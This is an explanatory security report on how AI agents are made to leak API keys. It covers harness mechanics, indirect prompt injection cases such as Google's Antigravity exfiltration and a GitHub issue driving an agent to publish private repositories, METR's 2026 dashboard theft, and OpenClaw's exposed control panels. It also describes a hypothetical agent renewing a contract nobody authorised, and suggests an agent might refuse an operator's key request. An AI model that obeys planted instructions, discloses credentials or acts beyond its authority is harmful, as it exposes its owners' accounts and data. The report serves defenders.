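# How AI agents are made to reveal API keys: exposed dashboards, prompt injection and the defences

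## How an AI agent comes to hold a key, and how it can be made to give it up

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a shell, an email account or a web client, in a loop until it finishes a task. Most of the services behind those tools require proof that the caller may use them. This is usually an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request (an API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other programs use). An agent that does useful work therefore has access to keys, and it also reads a lot of text written by strangers. An attacker who can get text in front of the agent can sometimes make it reveal a key.

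The program around the model, called the harness, runs the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model either produces a final answer or requests a tool call, such as running a command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, and Codex sends the accumulated history each time. The context is everything the model receives at a given step: instructions, messages, files and tool results. Whatever enters it tends to stay until the conversation ends or the harness replaces the older material with a summary.

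A credential, or secret, is any value that grants access, such as a password, an API key or an access token. Many credentials are bearer tokens, which the internet standard *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as tokens that anyone holding them can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving anything further. API keys mostly work like this in practice, which is why a key leaked as plain text is worth stealing.

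Agents need passwords and API keys to act for their owners inside other people's services. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026) describes an agent that introduced itself on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as having access to its owner's calendar and smart-home controls. If that was true, the owner had given the agent a password or an API key for each. Such secrets are often kept in the agent's configuration files or in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts and that the program by default passes on to any other program it launches. Some developers write the key into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, so the model has it from the start. A key can also appear in a tool result when the agent opens a file that contains one or runs a command that prints one.

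### One authenticated call, step by step

Suppose a developer has stored a token for GitHub, the code-hosting service, in an environment variable and asks an agent with shell access to list the open bug reports in a private GitHub repository.

1. The harness assembles the context and sends it to the model provider. This request needs a key of its own, for the provider, and the harness puts that key in a header, a line of metadata that travels beside the text. The model receives the text without the header, so it can read neither key yet. Any command it runs may be able to read both, if the harness has left them in the environment or in a file that the command can open.
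2. The model answers with a tool call: a command that will query GitHub. A well-written command refers to the token by the variable's name, and the value stays out of the context. Had the developer put the token in the system prompt, the model would have copied the value itself into the command, and the harness would have saved it with the rest of the conversation.
3. The harness runs the command. The shell swaps the name for the value, and the request leaves with the token in its authorization header. Code that the model wrote now holds the key in readable form, and the same code could as easily print it, save it or send it to a different address.
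4. GitHub checks the token and answers. The check covers the token and not the sender. If the command put the token in the web address instead of the header, a further copy probably exists by now, since, as Jones and Hardt warn, servers are very likely to log addresses.
5. The harness appends the output to the context. Usually that is a list of bug reports. If the command ran in a verbose mode, or an error message echoed the request, the output includes the token, and the model can read it at this step and at every later one.

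The model did not need to read the key at any of these steps. Something had to attach the key to the request, and in most set-ups that is code the model controls.

### Taking the key without the model, asking for it, and planting the request

An attacker may not need the model to get a key. Moltbook's public web pages contained an API key that opened the site's production database to anyone who looked at the source code, and the database held the keys of the agents registered there. Kirk notes that an outsider could have used those keys to post as any of the agents. Users of OpenClaw, the personal assistant for which Moltbook was built, similarly left control panels exposed. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained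 unauthorized access to secrets its users had stored. The paper notes that no model revealed anything in that case. These are ordinary web-security failures, and the agents matter only because they cause so many keys to be stored in one place.

Direct prompting means typing a request into the agent's own input, where the agent takes it to be from its operator. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in March 2026 an intruder found agents that one of its researchers had put online behind a login that had silently switched off. The intruder prompted one of them to reveal the API key for its model provider, then used the key (METR, 2026). The request needed no disguise, because an operator may have good reasons to ask an agent which key it is using. The fault lay with the access control, since the agent had no evidence that the intruder was not its operator.

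In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read on someone else's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a pull request (a proposed change to a code repository). Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and built what they describe as the first examples. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model.

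Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Bing Chat, GitHub's code-completion tool and their own chat applications, which had mock tools for search, email, an address book and long-term memory. In one test, instructions planted in a page the user had open led Bing Chat to coax out the user's name over several friendly turns and then press the user to follow a link. Such a link can carry the name to the attacker. In another test, an agent that could read and send email forwarded the planted text to the user's contacts, whose own agents might then read it. The Bing Chat test sought the user's name, but the group also listed credentials among the things such an attack could steal.

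These were demonstrations without reported success rates, and the mock tools returned prepared content. The injections into code completion worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger programs. The finding about Bing Chat's filter is still relevant. The filter blocked certain text when a user typed it but let the same text through when a web page supplied it.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

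Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A developer can write the database command in advance and pass the visitor's text separately, as a parameter, so that the database never interprets that text as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve it, the model receives the request and the hidden line as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and predicts what comes next.

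Harnesses label the text they send to the model. Codex, in Bolin's account, gives each message a role, with system instructions ranking above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. Developers can also train models to respect such rankings, or mark outside material as data. These labels make a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but they don't rule it out, because they are only more input to the same prediction. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) accordingly tells companies to assume that documents and tool responses can steer an agent as directly as its user can. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark by Liu and colleagues that tested ten defences and found none robust.

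David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully close the gap, though a better architecture could change that. A given model could still resist nearly every attack, but an attacker can rephrase and try again, and the operator has no guarantee like the one that query parameters give a database.

### Three conditions for disclosure

An outsider can use text to extract a key only if the text reaches the agent, the agent can read the key (in its context or through code it can run), and there is a channel through which the key can leave. These three conditions are adapted from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), in which the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" warned against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent.

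Direct prompting meets the third condition automatically, because the agent's reply goes to the attacker. In an indirect attack the reply goes to the victim, so the attacker needs another way to get the key out, and there are many. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that operations that seem only to read can also send data, because fetching a web address transmits the address and anything written into it. Willison adds images that load from an outside server and links that a user might click. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, lists API keys among the things that can leak where a service permits outbound traffic and email. The agent can also leak the key in a public comment or a log that outsiders can read.

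All of the conditions held at once in an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding environment. The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated the attack in 2025, and Willison relayed it. The firm hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page disguised as an integration guide. Google's Gemini model read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by having a browser agent visit a malicious site.

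Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is based on the idea that the attack fails if any one condition is missing. The rule allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in a session: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the inbox. The theft fails if the assistant processes only mail from trusted senders, runs where there is no private data, or needs a person to approve each outgoing draft. Meta concedes that human approval is weaker than it sounds, since people approve warnings without reading them.

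The conditions are necessary for disclosure and do not suffice for it. With all of them in place the model may still decline.

### From introduction to persistence

The three conditions describe the moment of the attack. Kenney and colleagues describe what comes before and after it, in a chain of five stages. They work at Corvic AI and test its credential vault in the same paper, so they have a stake in where the chain can be broken, but the chain does not depend on their product.

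In the first stage, introduction, the key reaches the agent, for example when a user pastes a cloud provider's key into a chat so that the agent can debug a script, or when a developer writes one into a prompt template, a notebook or a tool's configuration. During propagation, copies of the key end up in the conversation history, execution logs, the agent's memory store, generated code and error reports without anyone intending it. The trigger may come weeks later, and can be direct prompting, a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake by the model with no attacker involved. In the execution stage, somebody uses the key, and its permissions determine whether they can read a file, delete a database, run up a computing bill or move into neighbouring systems. The last stage is persistence, in which a long-lived bearer token keeps working outside the agent, the session and the company's own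 controls, even after the chat is deleted.

Not every theft passes through all five stages in order. An attacker can ask for a key that was never copied from its original environment variable. Persistence is arguably a property the token has from the day it is issued, rather than a stage. The chain is still useful for sorting defences. Keeping reusable keys out of both the context and the agent's runtime prevents introduction and propagation, but it does not affect execution and persistence, which depend on what the key permits and how long it remains valid.

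### The confused deputy

An attacker may not need to see the key. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, when someone with fewer privileges gets it to use its own on their behalf. Willison describes an example with a connector that gives agents access to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for attaching tools. An attacker files an issue in a public repository. The agent reads it, follows the instructions in it, opens the owner's private repositories and publishes what it finds there in a pull request. This exposes the private data without revealing the GitHub token. Kenney and colleagues write that an agent with no secret "can still invoke an authorized but destructive operation".

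An agent can become a confused deputy without anyone tricking it. OpenAI describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and renews it so that the work can continue. The credential is valid, and the vendor and the amount are within limits, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

Disclosure and misuse do different damage. An attacker who steals a key can use it from his own machine, at his own pace, without a model that might refuse. If he confuses the agent instead, he is limited to its tools and the length of the session, and has to get past the model each time. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". He also passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista that while a model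 processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An operator can revoke a leaked key, but replacing the key of a confused agent doesn't prevent further misuse, because the new key authorises the same requests and the agent will have it when it reads the next planted issue.

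## METR's agent dashboard and the login that switched itself off, March 2026

METR measures how well language models carry out long tasks as agents, so its staff use model providers' API keys every day. In March 2026 someone stole one of those keys by asking an agent for it. On 31 August 2026, after an investigation with its security consultants, Calif, METR published an account of the theft and of a second incident in May. It considers both near-misses.

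The theft began on a server outside METR's infrastructure. A researcher was running agents on a personal EC2 instance, a virtual machine rented from Amazon, and managed them through an agent dashboard, a web interface for configuring agents, reading their histories and sending them instructions. METR describes the app as "vibe-coded", which usually means that a language model wrote the code from a description and nobody read it closely. The researcher wanted to reach the dashboard from the internet, so they put it behind Google authentication, in which Google identifies each visitor who signs in and the app admits those it recognises. The machine also held an API key for METR's general account with a model provider that METR doesn't name.

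Then the login stopped working with no visible sign, and for several days anyone who came across the site could use the dashboard. The intruder prompted an agent to reveal its API key and also added an SSH key to the machine. SSH is the usual way to work on a remote server's command line, and the server admits anyone whose key is on its list, so the intruder could come back even if somebody repaired the login. Over three weeks the intruder used the stolen API key to run publicly available models, and the usage would have been worth about $600,000.

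METR paid none of this because the model developer had given it the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the figure is the commercial value of the credits, not a direct loss. Nobody has attributed the theft to a known group, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026).

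The damage stopped there partly because METR divides access to its data and credentials into four categories. The stolen key belonged to the second-lowest, which covers public models. A higher category covers keys for unreleased models, for models without their usual safeguards, and for the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. This researcher had no access to those keys. METR and Calif found no compromise beyond the one key.

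### How the intruder may have found the server

METR suspects that the intruder was searching recently registered websites, for example through certificate transparency lists, for vibe-coded sites with words related to language models or agents, in order to harvest exposed provider keys.

A website needs a certificate for browsers to open an encrypted connection to it without a warning. The certificate is a file, signed by a certificate authority, which confirms that an encryption key belongs to a particular site name. Authorities sometimes issue certificates to the wrong party, so under a system called certificate transparency they enter the certificates they issue in public logs, where the owner of a name can look for any he never requested. Chrome and Safari, which together have over 90% of the browser market, accept a server's certificate only if several logs contain it, according to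 *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024). So almost any site that works in a browser, even a side project on a rented server, has a certificate on public record, usually with the site's name in it.

Anyone can read these logs. *SoK* (2023), a survey of public logging systems, notes that an attacker can watch them for new names that may be vulnerable, which is more efficient than scanning the internet's numerical addresses. A site name that includes the word "agent" gives a better idea of what a machine is for than its numerical address does.

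The logs can omit the names of live sites, because a wildcard certificate covers every name under a domain without listing them. They can also include certificates for sites that never went online. If the intruder was using a list of names from the logs, a wildcard certificate might have kept the researcher's dashboard off it, but would not have fixed the login.

METR's explanation is plausible but would be hard to prove after the fact. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) describes a proper test. The researchers created 11 subdomains with random 12-character names and revealed them only by obtaining certificates for them. They ran the name server themselves and kept the machines' addresses out of the directories that translate addresses back into names. A visitor to one of those names had almost certainly learned of it from the certificate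 logs. METR's researcher wasn't running an experiment, and the intruder could also have found the dashboard through a shared link or an ordinary scan.

### What it means for a login to fail open

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, describes three possible outcomes of a login check in its guide *Fail Securely*. The check can allow the request, refuse it, or break. When it breaks, a fail-closed system refuses the request and a fail-open system lets it through. OWASP advises developers to write the check so that a failure is handled the same way as a refusal.

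METR attributes the theft to a fail-open flaw but has not published the code. The pseudocode below illustrates what such a flaw can look like, next to a version without it.

```
# ILLUSTRATIVE ONLY. This is not METR's code.

function may_enter_FAIL_OPEN(request):
    if the login settings are missing:
        return ALLOW        # no login set up, so skip it
    try:
        user = ask_identity_provider(request)
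        if user is on the list: return ALLOW
        return REFUSE
    on error:
        write the error to the log
        return ALLOW        # don't lock people out over a glitch

function may_enter_FAIL_CLOSED(request):
    if the login settings are missing:
        return REFUSE
    try:
        user = ask_identity_provider(request)
        if user is on the list: return ALLOW
    on error:
        write the error to the log
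    return REFUSE           # anything short of a clear yes ends here
```

The identity provider, Google in METR's case, is the outside service that confirms who the visitor is. The two versions behave identically as long as everything works.

| Situation | Fail-open design | Fail-closed design |
|---|---|---|
| Valid login, person on the list | Access | Access |
| Valid login, person not on the list | No access | No access |
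| Missing configuration | Access for everyone, until somebody notices | No access for anyone, including the owner |
| Unreachable identity provider | Access for everyone, until the provider is back | No access for anyone, until the provider is back |
| Exception in the check | Access for whoever sent the request | No access for whoever sent the request |

METR's dashboard was open for several days. That fits a missing setting, or an error that recurred at every request, better than an outage at Google, but this is a guess based on the duration. A missing setting is also an easy mistake to make. A developer testing an app on his own laptop may not want to sign in each time, so it is convenient if the code skips the login when nobody has configured one. If he later copies the app to a public server and forgets the settings, it starts normally and lets everyone in.

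An exception in the check is dangerous because an attacker may be able to cause it. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example from networking. A switch normally sends traffic only to its intended recipient, but when its address table overflows, it may broadcast the traffic to every machine on the network. An attacker can cause this by flooding the table with false entries.

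Even a sound check can also fail to protect anything if an error elsewhere keeps the program from running it. In an example from OWASP, a program first marks the user as an administrator, then runs some code that may fail, and only then looks up the user's real role. If the code fails, the program never reaches the lookup and the user remains an administrator. The fix is to start by marking the user as a non-administrator. MITRE lists a related weakness, "Non-exit on Failed Initialization", under its fail-open entry. In that case, a program keeps running after an error at start-up. An agent dashboard that cannot find its login settings should not start.

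Strangers can also get past a login that is working. The OpenClaw control panels that people left open to the internet in January 2026 trusted visitors who seemed to be connecting from the machine running the panel.

Developers sometimes choose to let a product fail open. MITRE says they want it to "fail functional", which keeps down administration and support costs. Refusing access can also be dangerous, as when an electronic door stays locked during a fire. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that denying access may no longer be an adequate default now that software runs cars and planes. Neither reason supports letting an agent dashboard fail open, since the worst result of failing closed there is usually that a researcher can't reach his agents for an afternoon.

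The fault also occurs in code that language models didn't write. GCVE's database entry *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* linked 129 published vulnerabilities to this weakness in late August 2026. One of them was in OpenClaw, whose code for handling messages from the chat program Mattermost could fail open when a message arrived without its channel type.

### Why ordinary testing misses it, and which tests do not

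Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder explained in 1975 why such faults survive, in a passage that Levchenko reproduces in the lecture slides *Principles* (2017). They recommended that a system deny access by default and grant it only under stated conditions. A mistake in such a system tends to shut out people who should get in, and they complain. A mistake in a system that admits everyone except those it has a reason to exclude tends to let in people who should be kept out. This "may go unnoticed in normal use", since normal use doesn't usually include attempts to get in without permission.

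METR's researcher could have used the dashboard every day without noticing that the login was off, because an authorised user gets in whether or not it works. The login page would have been missing, but many sites keep users signed in for days or weeks, so its absence is easy to overlook.

A more careful developer might try to sign in with an account that isn't on the list. This test would catch a login that never worked, but not the fail-open function above, which rejects the wrong account as long as the settings are present and the identity provider responds. The developer would reasonably conclude that the login works and put the app online, but the login would let the wrong accounts in the first time either condition failed. MITRE lists this "false sense of security" among the consequences of failing open.

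To catch the fault, somebody has to break the login on purpose. OWASP's *2.6 Fails securely*, an annotated item from a checklist for testing web applications, tells the tester to look for an error that disables authentication entirely, to take the database offline and see whether the application still lets him in, and to find out whether the login depends on an outside service. For an agent dashboard, this comes to four tests:

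- start the app without its login settings;
- cut its connection to the identity provider;
- force an error inside the check;
- after each of these, try to get in from a browser that has never signed in.

The app passes if it refuses the visitor or doesn't start. The tester should also send a request directly to the address where the dashboard receives instructions for the agents. A developer can protect the page but forget that address, and an intruder can send instructions to it without opening the page. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

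The login needs to be tested after release as well as before, because a later update can remove a setting that was present during the first test. A small program on another machine could request the dashboard every few minutes without logging in and raise an alarm if a request succeeds. With such a monitor, METR would probably have learned of the exposure within minutes. According to the OWASP checklist, most web frameworks already handle authentication errors correctly, which is a good reason to use their login code instead of having a model write new code.

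### What the agent added to the open server

The intruder got in through the broken login, and the key was on the machine behind it, neither of which was an agent's fault. But the same broken login on a more conventional website would probably have done less harm. A stranger who gets into an online photo album can view and delete the photos, but the album has no feature that displays the server's API keys. An agent will attempt whatever the visitor types, within the limits of its tools and training. If the agent has a shell, a visitor to the dashboard can do nearly anything on the machine that the agent can, without finding another flaw.

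The agent also saved the intruder some work, since asking it for the key was enough. Without an agent to ask, a thief going through many unfamiliar sites would have to search each server for its key. METR does not report the wording of the request or name the model, so its account is not evidence of how easily any particular model reveals a key.

The agent could reasonably have refused to reveal the key, even to its real operator. Operators seldom need an agent to recite a key, since they can usually look at their own configuration or create a new key in their account with the provider. But I expect a refusal would have made little difference, because the intruder also gained SSH access.

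With a command line on the machine and the same permissions as the agents, the intruder could have read the key from wherever the harness read it.

METR does not say how the intruder added the SSH key. If the intruder used a dashboard feature or another route that involved no model, the agent's refusal would have delayed the intruder by a few minutes. If the intruder told an agent to add the SSH key, the agent would have had to refuse that too, although it is a routine and legitimate request from operators. It would also have had to refuse every harmless-looking command that happened to print the API key.

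A refusal might have stopped the intruder. Someone harvesting keys from a long list of sites may well move on when the first request fails, and METR's suspicion about the certificate lists suggests this intruder was doing that. But the intruder also secured a way back in, so one refusal probably wouldn't have been enough.

Even without the key, anyone who could type into the dashboard could put its agents to work on METR's credits. The key was a bearer token, so the intruder could use it without the dashboard, even after the days of exposure were over. A fail-closed login would have prevented both the misuse of the agents and the theft of the key. Making the key unreadable to every process on the machine would have prevented only the theft.

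### Three weeks of use that nobody noticed

METR gives three reasons why it did not notice the usage. First, its staff were used to evaluations that consume very many tokens, and their work with unreleased models had accustomed them to strange errors, including rate-limit messages (a rate limit is the provider's cap on how much a customer may use in a given time). Many of those errors are spurious and unrelated to high usage. Second, not all users of METR's internal usage dashboard could see the data on rate-limited requests. Third, METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so its spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on a key of this kind.

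Most companies would at least have had an invoice to alert them, but METR had only the volume of use to go by. That is a poor warning sign at METR, whose normal work also produces high volumes. The origin of the requests might have been a better sign, since the intruder was presumably not using METR's usual machines, but that depends on what the provider lets its customers see.

Eventually METR recognised that the increase was not part of an evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. It revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server, copied its disk for analysis and replaced every credential stored there. It also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop, and alerted the AI company whose models the intruder had been using. Calif checked the findings and made its own assessment, while METR searched for further damage by hand and with agents.

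METR then expanded its rules for employees and contractors, particularly on putting its credentials or data on machines it doesn't run. Researchers now need a security review before putting an application online. METR also extended its monitoring, worked to eliminate meaningless alerts, and added spending alerts to keys where it could. As part of wider changes after both incidents, it hired a security lead, shortened the life of credentials and narrowed some permissions. None of the changes METR listed is meant to make agents better at refusing, which is consistent with treating the theft as a failure of access control.

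### What the attackers of May 2026 were after

In early May somebody tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to have a financial motive and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR watched the hackers probe its public systems, which they did with heavy use of agents to search for vulnerabilities. They tried stolen passwords, scanned newly deployed services, and tried to obtain access tokens and phish staff.

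During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database query function through its public transcript viewer. A bug in the function could have given outsiders access to unpublished evaluation data, including some from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the function in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or obtained any non-public data. METR has since separated its public applications from its internal infrastructure.

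METR does not link the two incidents to the same people, but the intruder in March stole a key and used it to run models, and the attackers in May may have wanted access to models that they could not simply buy. Almost every agent that runs on a commercial model needs a provider key, so an exposed agent dashboard can be worth attacking for the key alone, even if the agent has no access to email, files or anything else belonging to its owner.

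## OpenClaw control panels left open to the internet, January 2026

Two months before the theft at METR, thousands of people put a similar dashboard online, the control panel for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp. It can read email, manage a calendar and run shell commands, so it often holds credentials for many services.

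The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, raised trademark concerns. By the end of that week it was called OpenClaw, according to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys. Reports from January use all three names.

The central part of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that connects the model to the owner's chat apps and tools and gives access to the settings and past conversations. One way to use the gateway is through the control panel, OpenClaw's agent dashboard. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Censys notes that the project recommended reaching the panel from elsewhere through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection for people who can already log in to the machine.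 Many owners put the panel on the public internet instead.

### What O'Reilly found

In late January, Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester who founded the security firm Dvuln, searched for OpenClaw control panels reachable from the internet and found hundreds. He described them in an article, which AppSec Adventures' *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026) summarises under the same title.

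Through a misconfigured panel, an outsider could read the agent's complete configuration file. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that this file contained every credential the agent used, including API keys, chatbot tokens, and signing keys. The outsider could also download months of private messages and attachments, write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, and change the agent's replies before the owner read them.

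MITRE's (2026) review of attacks on OpenClaw dates the finding to 25 January and adds that O'Reilly also prompted an agent through the panel's chat window. He got the agent to use its skills (add-on packages that teach it new tasks), which gave him root access inside its container. Root access means full administrator rights, and a container separates a program from the rest of the machine. He could get the keys without the model's help because the panel displayed the configuration file.

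*Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes reporting by Connor Jones in which O'Reilly says that eight of the panels he examined by hand had no authentication and let anyone run commands and view the configuration. The rest, a majority, had "varying levels of protection".

### How a stranger came to look like the owner

Some of the open panels had a login problem that arose when their owners put a common piece of web software in front of the gateway. The owners could easily have missed it.

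1. The gateway gave special treatment to connections from its own machine. A computer can reach itself at a reserved address, 127.0.0.1, known as the loopback address, and traffic from outside doesn't normally arrive from there. The gateway took such a connection to be the owner's and approved new devices on it automatically.
2. An owner who wanted to use the panel from elsewhere installed a reverse proxy, such as nginx or Caddy. This is a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program, often on the same machine.
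3. A stranger's request reached the proxy, which opened a connection of its own to the gateway. That connection came from 127.0.0.1.
4. The proxy wrote the stranger's real address into a forwarding header, which exists for this purpose.
5. The gateway used the header only if the owner had entered the proxy in a setting called `trustedProxies`. If that list was empty, the gateway ignored the header, looked at the address of the connection and classed the stranger as local.

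Ignoring the header was reasonable because anyone can write one, and a gateway that accepted every header would let a stranger claim to be at 127.0.0.1. But the gateway then treated the connection's source address as the origin of the request. It should have treated the origin of any request with an unverified header as unknown.

O'Reilly wrote the fix himself. *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (O'Reilly and Steinberger, 2026) changed the gateway on 26 January so that it doesn't treat a connection as local if it has a forwarding header from an unlisted proxy. The gateway also logs a warning that identifies the setting the owner needs to fill in. The table is based on this code.

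| Source of the request | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's browser on the same machine | Local | Local |
| A stranger, through a listed proxy | Remote | Remote |
| A stranger, through an unlisted proxy | Local | Not local, and refused if the gateway has no login |
| A stranger, through a proxy that adds no forwarding header | Local | Local |

The last row is still a weakness because the fix works only if the proxy adds a header. Nginx, for example, adds it only if its owner configures it to.

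*Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026), written for the company Pillar Security, traces a second fault in the gateway's source code. The gateway required no login if the owner had set neither a password nor a token. The two faults made each other worse, because an owner might have thought a login unnecessary while only his own machine could reach the gateway, and then a proxy made it reachable from anywhere.

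It is less clear how far a stranger could get if the owner had set a password. O'Reilly and Steinberger describe the proxy fault as "potentially bypassing authentication", while Fogel and Cohen write that the gateway automatically trusted proxied connections.

### A check that runs and reaches the wrong answer

OpenClaw's missing-password fault made the login fail open, like the one on METR's dashboard. In the proxy fault, by contrast, the check ran without an error and correctly matched the address to 127.0.0.1, but it was checking the proxy's address instead of the visitor's.

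The usual advice to refuse access whenever a check fails would not have helped, because this check didn't fail. The log would have shown a successful local connection. A tester would not have found the fault by cutting the gateway's network connections or forcing an exception in its code.

To find the flaw, someone had to connect from another network, through the proxy, with a browser that had never signed in. A developer working on his own laptop wouldn't normally do this, and he would see the correct behavior there because his connection really is local.

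O'Reilly told 404 Media, in *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, that misplaced trust in proxies had been a problem in ordinary software for decades. In his view, the change was that people with little experience of servers were now building and running complex systems. He supports this but thinks they will have to learn security as quickly as they learn to build.

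### How many panels were exposed

Published counts of exposed panels range from hundreds to 135,000, but they don't all measure the same thing. Accounts of O'Reilly's own search range from hundreds to more than 1,800. A University of Hong Kong alert, HKU ITS's *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, reports more than 900 "unauthenticated" instances. That description is hard to reconcile with the eight that O'Reilly found open, so 900 is more likely the number of panels that a scanner could reach.

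The number of OpenClaw control panels that Censys found on the internet grew from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week. Censys searched for web pages with the control panel's title, which a browser receives before anyone logs in. Most of the panels required a token after that, so the count is a poor measure of how many a stranger could enter.

Other companies counted differently. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* added up what it observed over almost two weeks. longform.social cites a February figure from SecurityScorecard and a later one from Censys.

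| Date (2026) | Who counted | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | O'Reilly | Hundreds | Panels he could reach; eight of those he examined had no login |
| Late January | HKU ITS | Over 900 | Instances it calls unauthenticated |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Pages with the panel's title; most required a token |
| Early 2026 | Cyera | 24,478 | Distinct servers running OpenClaw, found through Shodan |
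| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Instances observed during the period |
| February | SecurityScorecard, relayed by longform.social | 135,000 | Exposed instances |
| 31 March | Censys, relayed by longform.social | 63,070 | Live instances |

longform.social reads the last two rows as a fall of about 53% in six weeks. Some of that may be real, but the figures come from different scanners, and the difference between their methods could account for much of it.

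A scan can also miss panels, since some are probably hidden behind reverse proxies and tunnels, as Underhill (2026) points out in *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. The proxy fault occurred in those set-ups, so even a large count of visible panels could leave out many of the vulnerable ones. He adds that a visible panel is at some risk even if its login works, because attackers can identify the software, look for weaknesses in it and try to guess the token.

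The sources also disagree about why so many panels were public. Bitdefender reported in February that OpenClaw accepted connections on all of a machine's network addresses by default, whereas Censys says that by default it listened only locally. The project's code supports Censys's account, because the security audit in the version that O'Reilly and Steinberger edited treats the loopback address as the default. Most owners of exposed panels had therefore probably changed a setting or added a proxy, perhaps by following someone's instructions.

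### What visitors tried at a decoy gateway

Attackers were also looking for these gateways. Fogel and Cohen put a honeypot online, a decoy that imitated an OpenClaw gateway on its usual port and recorded the requests it received. They then compared these requests with OpenClaw's source code. The first probes arrived within minutes, and requests written for the gateway's protocol arrived within hours. Fogel and Cohen published their results on 29 January, three days after the repairs.

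Some visitors tried prompt injection. Others, whom Fogel and Cohen consider more sophisticated, bypassed the model and called the gateway directly. The report doesn't give each group's share. In its published samples, no visitor prompts the model for a key, and the only chat messages are greetings, which Fogel and Cohen class as tests of the message format.

The traffic came from seven internet addresses, one of which sent 67% of it. Requests for a list of the machines connected to the gateway made up 16% of the total. With so few visitors, these percentages mostly reflect what one of them was doing and are a poor guide to how attackers in general divide their effort.

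A visitor could get API keys from an exposed gateway without prompting the model. In a session that Fogel and Cohen reproduce, the visitor connected, checked that the gateway was running, listed its agents and conversations, and requested its configuration. On a real gateway, that last request returned the keys for the model providers, the gateway's own password and the tokens for its chat accounts in plain text. Fogel and Cohen traced the function that returns the configuration back to its first version and found that it had never masked the secrets.

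METR's intruder asked an agent for its key, but an intruder in an OpenClaw gateway could get all the keys with one ordinary request. Prompting matters more when an attacker can message the agent but cannot reach its gateway, as in the email challenge where 6,000 attempts failed. Marr, in *Clawdbot (Moltbot)*, claims that attackers extracted API keys this way in January by replying to agents that owners had connected to the social network X. He works for a company that sells vulnerability scanning, and he gives no figures or transcripts.

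Fogel and Cohen probably overstate how well the visitors knew the software. Some of the requests they print called a command-running method that the gateway doesn't have, yet they write that every method the visitors tried exists in OpenClaw's code, and conclude that the attackers had read it. They suspect that those requests came from a scanning toolkit built for a flaw in a different product, with OpenClaw's file paths added. They also take attempts to connect with an older version of the protocol as a sign that attackers were finding unpatched gateways, but the attempts show only that attackers were looking for them.

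### Repairs, and the same mistake in other places

On 26 January, the project corrected how the software handled proxies, made a password or token compulsory by default, and removed the setting that switched the login off. Over the following months, researchers found several more ways to get past the gateway's checks, many of which again involved a request that appeared to come from a safe source.

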